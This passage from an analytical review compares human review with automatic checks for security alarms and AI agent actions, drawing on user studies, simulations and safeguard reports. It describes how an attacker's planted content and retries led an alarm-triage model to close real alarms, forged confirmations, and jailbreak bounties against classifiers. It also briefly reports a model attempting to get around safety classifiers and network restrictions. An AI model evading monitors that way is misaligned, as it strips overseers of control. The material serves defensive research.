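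That is far above the 5% in the worked example. If a reviewer upheld 52% of false alarms at the sensitive threshold, there would be about 520 wrongful halts a day, five times as many as under the strict automatic system, so the reviewer would hardly be protecting innocent users. The participants were students working on invented patients, however, and professional reviewers may be harder to mislead. *Black Box Warning* cites a study in which clinicians accepted a computer's wrong diagnosis of an irregular heart rhythm in a quarter of cases.

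Experience reduces automation bias but does not eliminate it. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all right, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

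An attacker who lowers the classifier's score may therefore also influence the person meant to check it. Asking reviewers for their own verdict before showing them the score would be a simple precaution, though it would add time to every case.

People do not always follow an automated aid's recommendations. In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, a study of a computer aid that recommended manoeuvres, participants followed 75% of its correct recommendations and 57% of its wrong ones. They could sometimes tell the difference, but not reliably. *Supporting detection of hostile intentions* notes that a person with an automated aid usually performs better than the person alone but worse than the aid alone. Adding a person therefore tends to lower accuracy when the aid is the more accurate of the two.

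### False alarms and missed warnings

Automatic aids that raise many false alarms affect people differently from aids that miss many problems. Researchers distinguish compliance, which means acting when an alarm sounds, from reliance, which means assuming all is well when none does. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley studied both in 2007 by having 32 students do a tracking task while monitoring a system with an imperfect aid.

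An aid that missed problems mainly reduced reliance, so students checked the system more for themselves. False alarms reduced both compliance and reliance, and harmed overall performance more than misses did. A flood of decoys could therefore leave reviewers less ready to respond to real alarms, even after the queue is clear.

This seems to conflict with the prescribing experiment, where medical students accepted too many false alerts. Differences in experience may explain this. The students worked through only nine scenarios, so they had little chance to learn that the system was unreliable, while someone who sees false alarms all day soon learns to doubt them. A new reviewer may therefore halt too many innocent users at first and dismiss too many attacks a few months later. An operator who tests reviewers only during training would miss the change.

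### People supervising AI agents

Part of one recent experiment's design resembled confirm-first. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated agent through a day of email, travel and errands. The agent attempted 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

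One group decided on every action and approved 40.3% of the excessive ones (96 of 238). In another group, a model allowed eight actions itself and passed the other ten, including all seven excessive ones, to the person. This group approved 46.1% of the excessive actions (142 of 308). The difference could be due to chance, but the filtering clearly did not greatly reduce these approvals, even though it raised the share of prompts that deserved a refusal from 39% to 70%.

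The prompts described each action in the same neutral words for both groups. People in the filtered group had no explanation of why the model had passed an action to them, so they may not have realised that it was suspicious. A real alarm would normally include that explanation.

Some of these approvals may have been reasonable. In the first group, 88% allowed the agent to call the airport and confirm the flight, which the user had not requested but might well have welcomed. The approval rates measure how often people let an agent exceed its task, and people would probably approve an obvious attack less often.

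Programmers also often fail to fix coding agents' mistakes when nothing draws attention to them. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people with at least basic Python skills complete tasks with a coding agent. Some of the agent's code contained a hidden defect but passed the automatic checks. The researchers warned participants in the instructions that these checks covered only basic functions. Participants fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases (39%). In 34 of the 43 cases where they didn't, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

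An operator therefore can't rely on reviewers to say when they need a second opinion. Time was a better clue, since participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Skill also seemed to matter. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the defects and beginners fixed 17%, but there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners.

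Dissanayake and colleagues also tested whether an obvious failure made people more careful. Participants fixed a hidden defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came immediately after a visible one, but in only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The samples are small, but the results suggest that the extra care may fade quickly. A reviewer who has just confirmed a real attack may be alert for the next alarm but much less alert an hour later.

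The best-known experiment with security analysts is Microsoft's randomised trial of Security Copilot, an AI assistant that summarises incidents and helps with investigations. Microsoft reported that experienced professionals were 22% faster and 7% more accurate with it. Ndichu and colleagues classify the trial as evidence from vendors or unreviewed papers. The averages also don't show how often analysts notice the assistant's mistakes, the most important measure when an attacker can deceive it.

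### Planted cases and rewards

A common proposal is to mix known dangerous cases into a reviewer's work, so that danger seems less rare and the operator can measure how much the reviewer misses. Airports do this by adding images of weapons to X-rays of real bags.

Planted cases are more dependable for measuring how well people detect targets than for improving their detection. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways to help people find rare targets, including making them respond more slowly, but only one worked, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. People found more rare targets when they also had short bursts of searching with common targets and feedback, but this increased false alarms. In breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases did not raise detection above what a second reader achieved.

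Planted cases also use up review capacity. To make half of all alarms dangerous at the sensitive threshold, the operator would have to add 905 planted dangerous alarms a day to the 95 real ones. At ten minutes per alarm, this would require about 19 more reviewers. Short bursts of planted cases at the start of a shift would take much less reviewer time. With even a handful a day, the operator could eventually tell whether a reviewer was upholding 90% of real alarms or 40%.

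Rewards can also help. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that people detected rare targets faster and more accurately with unequal rewards than with equal ones, though rarity still had a stronger effect than reward. An operator who judges reviewers by how many alarms they close is rewarding them for volume when they should be rewarded for detecting rare threats.

Training can also show people the system's mistakes. *Check the box!* cites earlier research in which people who had seen a system make errors during training checked its output more afterwards. In the coding study, participants fixed 28% of hidden defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing how their earlier solutions had performed. Practice could explain some of that improvement.

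### Fewer prompts

The fall from 17% to 5% in the Anthropic study suggests that people would do better if they saw fewer prompts. But even testers who had seen few prompts approved about five in six dangerous commands, so reducing the number of prompts may keep people from getting worse without making them good at the task.

In Yan's experiment, a third group set a rule in advance of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. This cut the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but the group blocked fewer excessive actions than the people who decided on all 18. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which put off most decisions until the agent was already working. They then approved 67% of the excessive actions that came up. Setting the rules may have made them feel that they had already dealt with the risk, though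 the experiment didn't test this.

Reviewing a plan before the agent starts is another way to reduce interruptions. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, compared four kinds of supervision with 48 people. Agents took fewer problematic actions when supervision centred on a plan, but people did not improve as much at stopping such actions once they were visible. Plan review works by preventing problematic actions, so it would help little with an alarm about an outside attacker, who does not submit a plan for review.

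### Better evidence

People may also approve dangerous actions because the approval prompt leaves out what makes them dangerous. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that asks to send a report to an approved auditor. The request looks harmless, but several steps earlier the agent filled the report with raw invoice data that the user had said not to send.

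They gave 80 volunteers different versions of such prompts, 20 people to each version. Each person judged six harmless requests and six dangerous ones.

| What the prompt showed | Dangerous requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Details, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
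| The same facts, organised around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from adding information. Organising it better may have helped further, but that difference could be due to chance. When the danger depended on a link between several earlier steps, people approved seven of 30 dangerous requests with each of the last two versions.

Half the requests were dangerous, which makes the trade-off look better than it would in ordinary use. If only one request in 1,000 were dangerous and the approval rates stayed the same, replacing the shortest prompt with the best one would lead people to refuse about 190 more harmless requests for each additional dangerous one they stopped. People would presumably refuse fewer harmless requests if dangerous ones were that rare, but they would probably also miss more of the dangerous ones.

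More information can also create false confidence. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested a redesigned record of an agent's work that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The 12 participants found errors faster, but their overall accuracy hardly changed, and when they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. Across the studies, people who accepted wrong answers often pointed to the agent's "reasonable" process. In the experiment on recommended manoeuvres, showing more of the aid's reasoning didn't significantly change how often people followed its wrong advice.

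The two projects showed people different information. Hossain and colleagues gave reviewers the user's original restriction and a record of events that did not depend on the agent's account. This is a reason for an AI service to show reviewers what the software recorded rather than a fluent summary of why the case looks safe or dangerous.

### A second reviewer

The remedies that failed in Wolfe and colleagues' experiments included having two people search together. Targets are equally rare for both people, and each may rely on the other to do some of the searching. Separate reviews prevent that reliance, but their value depends on how the operator combines the verdicts.

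Suppose each of two reviewers upholds 60% of real alarms and 5% of false ones, and their mistakes are independent. If one vote is enough for a halt, together they uphold 84% of real alarms and 9.75% of false ones. If both must agree, as under the EU's rule for remote identification, they uphold only 36% of real alarms. An operator worried about missed attacks should let either reviewer order the halt, and require both only for responses that are hard to undo.

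Having a second person review permission prompts may add less than a classifier. If two people each independently refused 13.6% of dangerous commands, at least one would refuse about 25% of them, far below the 89% that Anthropic's classifier blocked alone.

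## Simulations and attack tests of automatic and human-reviewed responses

Simulations can measure how much harm an attack does while a reviewer decides, which experiments with people rarely do. A simulation can repeat the same attacks under different response policies and time each one. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, did this for an invented company modelled on what Google has published about its own systems. The company's 200 employees and their software produce about 415,000 log entries a day. The paper is a single-author preprint, and the human reviewers in its experiments are simulated.

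Detection software combines suspicious log entries into alarms. A language model then labels each alarm malicious, harmless or in need of review. The comparison covers 73 attacks over a day and a half, and the software raised alarms for 39 of them.

Under the first policy, a simulated person reviews every alarm after a delay that depends on working hours. This policy contained 32 attacks, with a median time of 28.7 minutes, and required 76 reviews a day. Under the second, software immediately isolates the account or machine if the model is at least 80% confident that the alarm is malicious. The software closes alarms the model classifies as harmless and passes the rest to a person. This policy contained only 17 attacks, but the median time was 8.9 minutes and it required six reviews a day.

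### Halting activity and closing alarms

The automatic policy lets software halt activity without waiting for a person and close alarms that no person has seen. Halting sooner is unlikely to make a policy contain fewer attacks, but closing real alarms can.

Canale also tested alarm closing in isolation, with the model closing alarms it classified as harmless and leaving the rest for people. The smaller of two Google models left 17 of the 39 detected attacks with no open alarm, and the larger, Gemini 4, left 12. The automatic policy contained 15 fewer attacks than human review, so closing alarms could account for most or all of the difference.

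The comparison did not include a pause-first policy, which halts activity automatically but leaves people to close the alarms. Such a policy might contain about as many attacks as human review, and some of them sooner. But it would still need all 76 reviews a day, so it would save no staff time.

The automatic policy's speed makes up for its missed attacks only if attacks are short. Suppose every attack does steady damage until someone contains it, and treat the median times as averages. If an uncontained attack lasts *T* minutes, the detected attacks run for a total of

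- 32 × 28.7 + 7*T* minutes under human review;
- 17 × 8.9 + 22*T* minutes under the automatic policy.

The automatic policy does less damage only if *T* is below about 51 minutes. Someone copying a database might finish within that time, but an intruder with a stolen password could stay for weeks.

Two of the 16 automatic halts a day were wrongful. In one example, the software isolated an engineer who was dealing with an incident. A stricter policy, which required 95% confidence, made 14 halts a day, 1.3 of them wrongful. Over the day and a half, it reduced wrongful halts from three to two. Canale does not report how many attacks it contained.

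The simulated company suffers about 49 attacks a day, far more than a real one would, so wrongful halts would be a much larger share of all halts in a real company. If attacks were a hundred times rarer and harmless activity stayed the same, the automatic policy would make about one correct halt a week but still two wrongful ones a day.

The simulation may also overstate how well human review works, because it includes a delay for reviewers but states no error rate. If real reviewers missed 47% of the attacks that the simulated reviewers contained, human review would contain no more attacks than the automatic policy. The radiologists in the earlier experiment missed 30% of rare cancers, and at that rate human review would still contain more attacks. The testers in Anthropic's study approved 86% of dangerous commands, and reviewers who missed that many attacks would do much worse than the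 automatic policy.

### When the attacker can mislead the model

The language model cut the number of false alarms that reached people from 32.7 a day to about three. But it also closed many real alarms, and an attacker could make it do so more often.

Canale tested this with an automated attacker that could place misleading content in some of the records the model read. The attacker saw only the model's verdict and could try again. Even without misleading content, the smaller model closed 19 of 46 attack cases. The attacker got it to close 22% of the remaining cases at the first attempt and 56% within eight. Without misleading content, Gemini 4 closed four of 28 cases. The attacker got it to close 17% of the others at the first attempt, and three more attempts did not increase that share.

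The model's instructions already told it to treat everything in the records as untrusted, so such a warning is not enough. However, more than 80% of the attempts backfired, leading the model to call the case malicious. An operator who tracks repeated attempts from the same account could therefore catch many of these attackers before they succeed.

A fixed rule reduced the damage by letting the model close an alarm only if it was at least 90% confident and the detection software had given the case a risk score below 0.9. The attacker's success rate within eight attempts fell from 56% to 30% against the smaller model and from 17% to 8% against Gemini 4. The rule also helped when nobody was trying to mislead the model. With the smaller model, the number of detected attacks left without an alarm fell from 17 to 11, but people had 4.6 more false alarms to review each day.

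Canale then built a complete system in which a fixed policy first decides which alarms the model may close. Rare, severe signals and high-risk alarms go straight to people, and the model reviews only the rest. In three simulated periods, the software detected 127 of 209 attacks. People received alarms about 102 of these regardless of the model's decisions. The other 25 depended on the model, and Gemini 4 left at least one alarm open for each. It also cut false alarms from 17.8 a day to 5.8.

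The automated attacker could not hide any of the seven attacks it targeted in this system. It sometimes got the model to close one alarm, but each attack had raised another alarm that the attacker could not influence. This protection was incomplete, because in three new simulated periods without the automated attacker, Gemini 4 closed every alarm for four detected attacks.

Deciding before calling the model, rather than overruling it afterwards, cut calls to the model by 19% and sent the riskiest alarms to people sooner, but did not change the outcome for any alarm. The protection came from limiting which alarms the model could close. Without those limits, Gemini 4 would have hidden four attacks in the first three periods, although people would have seen 2.5 fewer false alarms a day.

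Better detection made a larger difference. In one period, people received alarms about 37% of attacks when Gemini 4 worked with a simpler detector and 67% when it worked with a better one, with the same number of false alarms. But even the complete system detected only 17% of attacks of types its detection rules had not been tuned for, compared with 88% of familiar types.

### A reward that favours closing alarms

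Training can also make a model too willing to close alarms. Canale used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, to train a small model to sort alarms. The model gained 1 point for closing a false alarm and lost 1 point for closing a real one. It gained 0.5 points for sending a real alarm to a person and nothing for sending a false one.

If *p* is the probability that an alarm is real, closing the alarm earns 1 − 2*p* points on average and sending it to a person earns 0.5*p*. Closing therefore earns more points whenever *p* is below 0.4. In the earlier worked example, alarms with as little as a 0.8% chance of being real were worth reviewing. A model that learned this reward perfectly would close many alarms that the operator in that example should want reviewed.

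Before this training, the small model closed 36% of real alarms about attack types it had never seen. After training, it closed between 43% and 86% of them across six runs. The reward may explain the increase, but the evidence is mixed. Raising the penalty for closing a real alarm from 1 point to 5 reduced these mistakes in one run and slightly increased them in another.

### Forged confirmations

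In some security tools, software both detects and confirms problems. *Forgeable Confirmation in Automated Computer Security Testing* (Fujiyama and Shamim, 2026) studied a tool that looks for weaknesses in other systems. When the tool detects a possible weakness, a fixed rule checks the other system's response and may label the finding "confirmed by observation". Staff are likely to treat a finding with this label as urgent. The study tested whether an outsider who controlled part of the response could get the tool to confirm a weakness that did not exist.

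The original rule confirmed 97% of the forged findings. A hardened rule required either evidence the outsider could not alter or agreement between at least two separate checks. It confirmed none of the forgeries but only 18% of the genuine findings, because most of the genuine ones had triggered just one check. A three-way policy used the hardened rule and sent unresolved cases to a person.

| Policy | Forged findings confirmed | Forged findings sent to a person | Genuine findings confirmed | Genuine findings sent to a person |
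|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original rule | 97% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Hardened rule | 0% | 0% | 18% | 0% |
| Three-way policy | 0% | 97% | 18% | 82% |

The test used 1,932 forged findings and 39 that the tool's own checks had labelled genuine, so some of those 39 labels could be wrong.

The three-way policy sends people almost all of the forged findings and, the table implies, about 32 of the 39 genuine ones, so people would have to tell them apart. It sent none of the 27 harmless cases that nobody had tampered with, which partly supports Fujiyama and Shamim's statement that it sends cases to people only during an attack.

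How well this works depends on the reviewer, and the study tested no people. If a reviewer upheld 90% of genuine cases and 5% of false ones, the share of genuine findings that are confirmed would rise from 18% to 92%, and about 5% of the forgeries would also be confirmed. If the reviewer accepted false cases as often as the medical students did in the prescribing experiment, at least half the forgeries would be confirmed.

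The policy also lets an attacker flood the operator with reviews. Every 100 forged findings create 97 reviews, which would take about 16 hours at ten minutes each. Research published in 2025 found that deliberately triggered false alarms can also erode content moderators' trust in the software that flags material for them.

Adding a panel of six language models as judges did not solve the problem. The panel confirmed only 6% of forged findings, but also only 55% of genuine ones. When the tool accepted a finding if either the original rule or the panel confirmed it, 99% of forgeries succeeded. The "either" rule from medical testing has this drawback because an attacker needs to fool only one of the two checks.

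Whether an outsider could forge a check depended mostly on whether they could alter the information it relied on. Fujiyama and Shamim used this to predict which of 16 further checks an outsider could forge, before attacking any of them. They were right about 13 under their original assumptions and about all 16 after they gave the attacker one more ability. The hardened rule works because it can confirm a finding from evidence that an outsider cannot alter.

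That protection fails if the system being tested is the attacker, because it can then see or influence the independent evidence. A similar problem could arise if an AI agent acts outside its limits and can edit the records its monitor uses.

The figures may not carry over to other tools, because 84% of the evidence came from one application. Shamim also works for the company that makes the tool, and Fujiyama is an unpaid contributor there.

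### A prompt the attacker cannot rewrite

People also need trustworthy evidence. Irshad, Mughees and colleagues (2026) studied AI agents that use a web browser on someone's behalf in *The Verifiable Action Card*. An ordinary permission prompt may describe an action in words taken from the web page or written by the agent. If an attacker controls the page, the prompt might read "save draft" when the action would send money to a stranger.

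Their alternative, the Verifiable Action Card, takes its facts from the action the browser is about to carry out. It shows the recipient, amount and destination in a part of the browser that the web page cannot change. It also warns the user if the recipient or amount was not in their original request, or if they had asked only for information. After the user approves, the software stops the action if the recipient or amount has changed.

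The researchers tested five language models on 13 attacks and 11 legitimate tasks. Across 293 trials, attacks succeeded 78% of the time with no prompt, 72% with an ordinary prompt and 0% with the card. The agents completed between 77% and 80% of the legitimate tasks in each condition.

No people took part; a fixed rule acted as the approver and refused every action that the card flagged as high-risk. The 0% therefore shows that the software flagged or stopped every harmful action the agents attempted. Automatically blocking all flagged actions would have achieved the same result. The approver for the ordinary prompt was also a fixed rule, which refused only when the description named an alarming action that the user had not requested.

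Real people would probably approve some flagged actions. In the card condition, agents reached the harmful step in 76% of attack trials. If people approved 24% of those actions, the rate for dangerous requests with the best prompt in Hossain and colleagues' experiment, about 18% of attacks would succeed. If people approved them as often as Anthropic's testers approved dangerous commands, about two-thirds of attacks would succeed. The true figures would be slightly lower, because the software also stops actions that change after approval.

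The card might also flag more legitimate actions in ordinary use. It caused no wrongful refusals in the test, but the researchers had designed the legitimate tasks so that a correctly working check would let them through. A user who tells an agent to "email the seller on this page" has not given the address, so the card could flag a legitimate message. A real user could approve it, while the simulated approver would always refuse. Users would also see almost as many prompts as before, an average of 0.94 per legitimate task instead of 1.00, so the card would do little to stop them from approving out of habit.

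Irshad and colleagues say they have not measured how often people would catch attacks, and they propose a study to find out. Their evidence is about permission prompts, but a reviewer who confirms alarms needs the same kind of protection. If the attacker can write the case description, the reviewer may dismiss a real alarm for the same reason that a user approves a harmful action.

### Two tests of Claude Code's automatic check

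The miss rate of the classifier that checks actions in Claude Code has varied widely between tests. In attack tests that Anthropic commissioned, it fell from 12% to 7% after the company hardened the classifier. In an independent stress test that used deliberately ambiguous tasks, the classifier missed 81% of dangerous actions.

These figures can both be right, because the tests used different kinds of cases. Attack tests measure whether the classifier recognises actions an attacker is trying to cause, while ambiguous tasks test whether it can tell how much the user has authorised. For example, a user who asks an agent to clear out old files may not say which files count as old. Deleting a particular folder could then be what the user wanted or a serious mistake, and the command might look the same in both cases.

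The miss rate in ordinary use therefore depends on how common each kind of case is, which neither test shows. If the two rates stayed the same, the classifier would miss about 14% of dangerous actions if one in ten came from an ambiguous task, and 44% if half did.

Asking the user makes more sense for ambiguous tasks than for most attacks, because the user knows what they meant and a classifier can only infer it. But the user has to read the confirmation prompt carefully, and people in Yan's experiment often approved actions that went beyond their request. A specific question, such as which folders to delete, might work better than another request to approve a command, though neither test compared the two.

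## What records from AI services, content moderation and security teams show

AI companies block answers automatically, without waiting for a person to confirm, because chatbots reply within seconds and a review would keep every flagged user waiting. People usually get involved afterwards, when the company decides what to do about the account. OpenAI's reviewers look at the surrounding conversation and the user's behaviour over time, because OpenAI accepts that software can detect a worrying signal without identifying what the user meant. This extra information should help reviewers avoid repeating the software's mistakes.

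OpenAI may then disable the account, ban the same person's other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones. Closing one account does little to stop an attacker who can replace it in five minutes, but linking a person's accounts could make bans a serious obstacle.

People also decide who gets a model with fewer restrictions. In June 2026, Anthropic released one model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 is for general use and has additional safeguards that block high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5 has the relevant safeguards lifted and is not generally available. When OpenAI prepared GPT-6 Astra for release in September 2026, it initially reserved the most advanced cybersecurity functions for a group of testers. NeuralTrust, which sells AI security products, reports that Anthropic also lifts some blocks on Claude Opus 5 for security professionals it has vetted.

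Vetting works like a permission prompt, because an applicant stays restricted if nobody answers the request. It also saves staff time, since they review a customer once instead of reviewing every alarm the customer's work would raise. But someone who steals a vetted account faces fewer automatic blocks.

Companies can also reduce false alarms by changing what they forbid. Opus 5 will look for weaknesses in source code, which programmers do routinely, but not in compiled programs, where attackers do it more often. In *Claude Opus 5*, the blogger thezvi cites Anthropic's claim that its classifiers would trigger 85% less often. Some of that reduction must come from permitting work that the old rules blocked, so the 85% figure doesn't measure how much more accurate the classifiers became.

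### Constitutional Classifiers

In January 2025, Anthropic published detailed results for automatic blocking in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues). The researchers trained classifiers on examples that a language model generated from written lists of permitted and forbidden topics. One classifier checked the request. Another checked the answer as it was generated and could stop it partway.

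They invited 405 people to attack an early version and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single approach that gets a model to answer nearly all dangerous questions in a field, in this case chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In more than 3,000 estimated hours, nobody got answers to all ten test questions with even half the detail an unprotected model would give. One apparent success turned out to be a software error that made the automatic response slightly late, letting through up to 128 tokens (words or parts of words) after the classifier had flagged the answer.

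The early version of the classifiers refused too many harmless requests. With an improved version, the model refused more than 95% of attacks in an automated test, compared with 14% without classifiers. The improved version increased refusals in real traffic by 0.38 percentage points, which would mean 3,800 more refusals a day for a service with a million daily requests. It also increased the cost of running the model by 23.7%.

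A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared several successors by the number of attacks that got detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions.

| System | Attempts by testers | Serious weaknesses found | Real requests refused | Running cost (previous system = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous system | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% | 100 |
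| One classifier that reads request and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Cheap classifier first, better one for what it flags | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe first, then probe and classifier together | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The probe in the last system is a very small classifier that reads the protected model's internal calculations. It checks all traffic and passes about 5.5% of it to a larger classifier.

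The clearest improvement is the lower cost. Cunningham and colleagues compare the final 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% from 2025, but their own measurement of the previous system was only 0.073%, so the new design doesn't explain most of the apparent fall. Finding only one weakness in 198,000 attempts is encouraging but could be partly luck, since we would expect between three and four at the previous system's rate.

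The 0.05% is an upper limit on false refusals, because some of the flagged requests were presumably real attacks. It was measured over a month in which the system classified real traffic without blocking anything. At that rate, a service with a million requests a day would refuse 500 of them. Reviewing each refusal for ten minutes would take 83 hours, which about ten reviewers could cover in a day, but the affected users would no longer get an immediate answer.

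None of these figures is a detection rate for real attackers, who may be more or less skilled than the testers. Experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system without the probe, though they needed automated tools and a lot of effort. The hypothetical developer that Clymer and colleagues describe prepares for such discoveries by adding new attacks to its training data and updating its models every 24 hours.

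Disguising a request can also make the answer worse. Cunningham and colleagues applied two disguises to a difficult science test, and Claude Opus 4's score fell from its usual 74% to 32% with one and 49% with the other. An attacker who gets past the classifier may therefore receive unreliable instructions, but the gap between the two scores suggests a better disguise could preserve more of the model's ability.

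The study also found that combining a classifier with a probe helped much more than combining two ordinary classifiers, which helped only modestly. The classifier and probe worked better together because their mistakes overlapped less, even though both learned from the same kind of examples. This adds to the earlier argument about correlated mistakes, because it suggests that a second check gains more from looking at different evidence than from being trained separately.

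### Software in the reviewer's place

Google DeepMind has deployed probes in Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best arrangement is a two-threshold policy that uses a language model instead of a human reviewer. The language model judges only the roughly 8% of requests whose probe scores fall between the thresholds.

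In tests by Kramár and colleagues, combining the probe with the language model produced fewer errors than using either alone, although the margins of error were wide. The combination cost about a fiftieth as much as sending everything to the language model. But they acknowledge that their methods do not greatly reduce the success of attackers who adapt. Replacing a slow reviewer with a fast one removes the queue, but attacks that neither check detects still get through.

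Claude Code uses a similar arrangement for coding agents' actions. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026), a fast first stage errs on the side of flagging actions, and a slower second stage reviews only those flagged. Claude Code blocks an action only if both stages flag it. Anthropic tested the stages on 10,000 actions from its employees' work, 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped, and 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data.

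| | Harmless actions blocked | Real excessive actions missed | Artificial leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The product rule from the theory of confirmation applies here, with software as the confirmer. The figures imply that the second stage upheld about 89% of the real alarms about excessive actions and 5% of the false ones. These rates are nearly the same as those the worked example assumed for a human reviewer, and the software achieved them without a queue.

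With only 52 real cases, though, the true miss rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. Anthropic collected these cases from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later. Harmful actions that nobody noticed are missing from the sample, and the classifier might do worse on those.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. For example, it might treat approval of one action as approval of a similar one. The user could easily correct this kind of mistake, which is a reason to ask people what they meant and leave detecting dangerous commands to software.

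Anthropic also limits the classifier's input to the user's messages and the agent's actions, leaving out the agent's explanations and the contents of files and web pages the agent has read. This prevents the agent, or an attacker who controls a web page, from sending arguments directly to the classifier. But it also means the classifier sometimes cannot identify where the agent got a detail, such as the name of a job it is trying to cancel.

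After three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code stops and asks the user what to do. If it is running unattended, it ends the session. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, harmless work would take about 5,000 actions on average to produce 20 blocks, so a session that reaches that limit sooner deserves attention. However, harmless work can also reach the limit sooner if one misunderstanding causes a series of false alarms.

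Such limits also help if the agent itself misbehaves. Anthropic reports that monitoring of Opus 5 inside the company caught occasional attempts by the model to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions.

### How people use permission prompts

In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and by August it put the figure at 97%. Users may have become less careful, or agents may have requested fewer questionable actions. A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, since a user who never made a mistake would approve 99% of prompts if one in 100 were dangerous. The controlled study of 1,053 testers is better evidence because the researchers knew which command was dangerous.

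Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before starting work. This suggests that they read plans more carefully than individual prompts, but they may reject a harmless plan because they want the work done differently, so the figure doesn't measure how many dangerous plans they would notice.

Many users also set the software to skip prompts. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule approving some system commands in advance. About 5% of users had approved every command, and another 43% had rules that Anthropic considers almost equivalent. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. Experiments in which every participant sees every prompt therefore overestimate how much protection prompts give in ordinary use.

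Anthropic also compared the harm done in real sessions from May and June 2026. It used sessions that its safety software had flagged, only from accounts that had agreed to share data. A model graded each session for how serious any harm was and how explicitly the user had requested the action. Harm counted as serious from 7 on a scale of 0 to 10, a level that corresponds to deleting rows from a company's live database.

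Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in automatic mode. Anthropic found that the share was higher with manual approval at every level of severity it tested.

These figures are weaker evidence than they first appear because they are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. Suppose serious harm occurs in 63 of every 100,000 sessions in both modes, and the safety software flags all of them. If it also flags 937 harmless manual sessions, 6.3% of the flagged manual sessions contain harm. If it flags 2,562 harmless automatic sessions, the share for automatic mode is 2.4%. The shares would differ greatly even though the two modes are equally dangerous. Differences in flagging could also hide part of automatic mode's advantage.

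Users also chose their own mode. If they follow Anthropic's advice to review high-stakes changes themselves, manually reviewed sessions will include more of the work that could cause serious harm. But automatic sessions probably run longer, which gives an agent more chances to cause harm. Accounts that agree to share their data may differ from those that refuse, and Anthropic doesn't say how many sessions it compared.

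The result fits the controlled study, since automatic checks did no worse than manual approval as people practise it. It cannot show whether automatic checks are more than twice as safe, or how they would compare with a careful reviewer.

Anthropic also cites the payroll company Gusto, where about 10% of sessions include a block, as evidence that the classifier works. But false alarms alone could explain that figure, because a session of 26 harmless actions has a 10% chance of at least one block if the false-alarm rate is 0.4% per action.

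### YouTube without its reviewers

Before March 2020, software flagged most of the videos that YouTube removed, but a person usually made the decision to remove them. When the pandemic kept many reviewers out of their offices that month, YouTube let software remove many more videos without human review. This was close to a switch from human confirmation to automatic responses, on a scale that would be hard to reproduce in an experiment.

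YouTube's transparency reports give the following approximate figures for the quarters before and after the change.

| | January–March 2020 | April–June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 6.1 million | 11.4 million |
| Removals appealed | 166,000 | 325,000 |
| Videos reinstated | 41,000 | 161,000 |
| Reinstated, as a share of appeals | 25% | 50% |
| Reinstated, as a share of removals | 0.7% | 1.4% |

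Removals nearly doubled, and the number of reinstated videos roughly quadrupled. Both changes are in the direction the theory predicts, with more harmful material caught and many more innocent people affected.

Users appealed fewer than 3% of the removals, so the reports don't show how many removals were wrong. The software made about 161,000 mistakes in the second quarter if every unappealed removal was correct, and more than five million if unappealed removals were wrong as often as appealed ones. The true number is presumably in between, because people are more likely to appeal when they think a removal was wrong, but many uploaders never bother to appeal.

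At the same time, YouTube lowered its threshold for removing videos related to violent extremism and child safety. It accepted less accurate removals to avoid missing dangerous videos, and removals in those areas more than tripled. Some of the additional mistakes therefore came from the lower threshold and some from the missing reviewers, but the totals don't separate them. People may also have uploaded different videos during lockdown.

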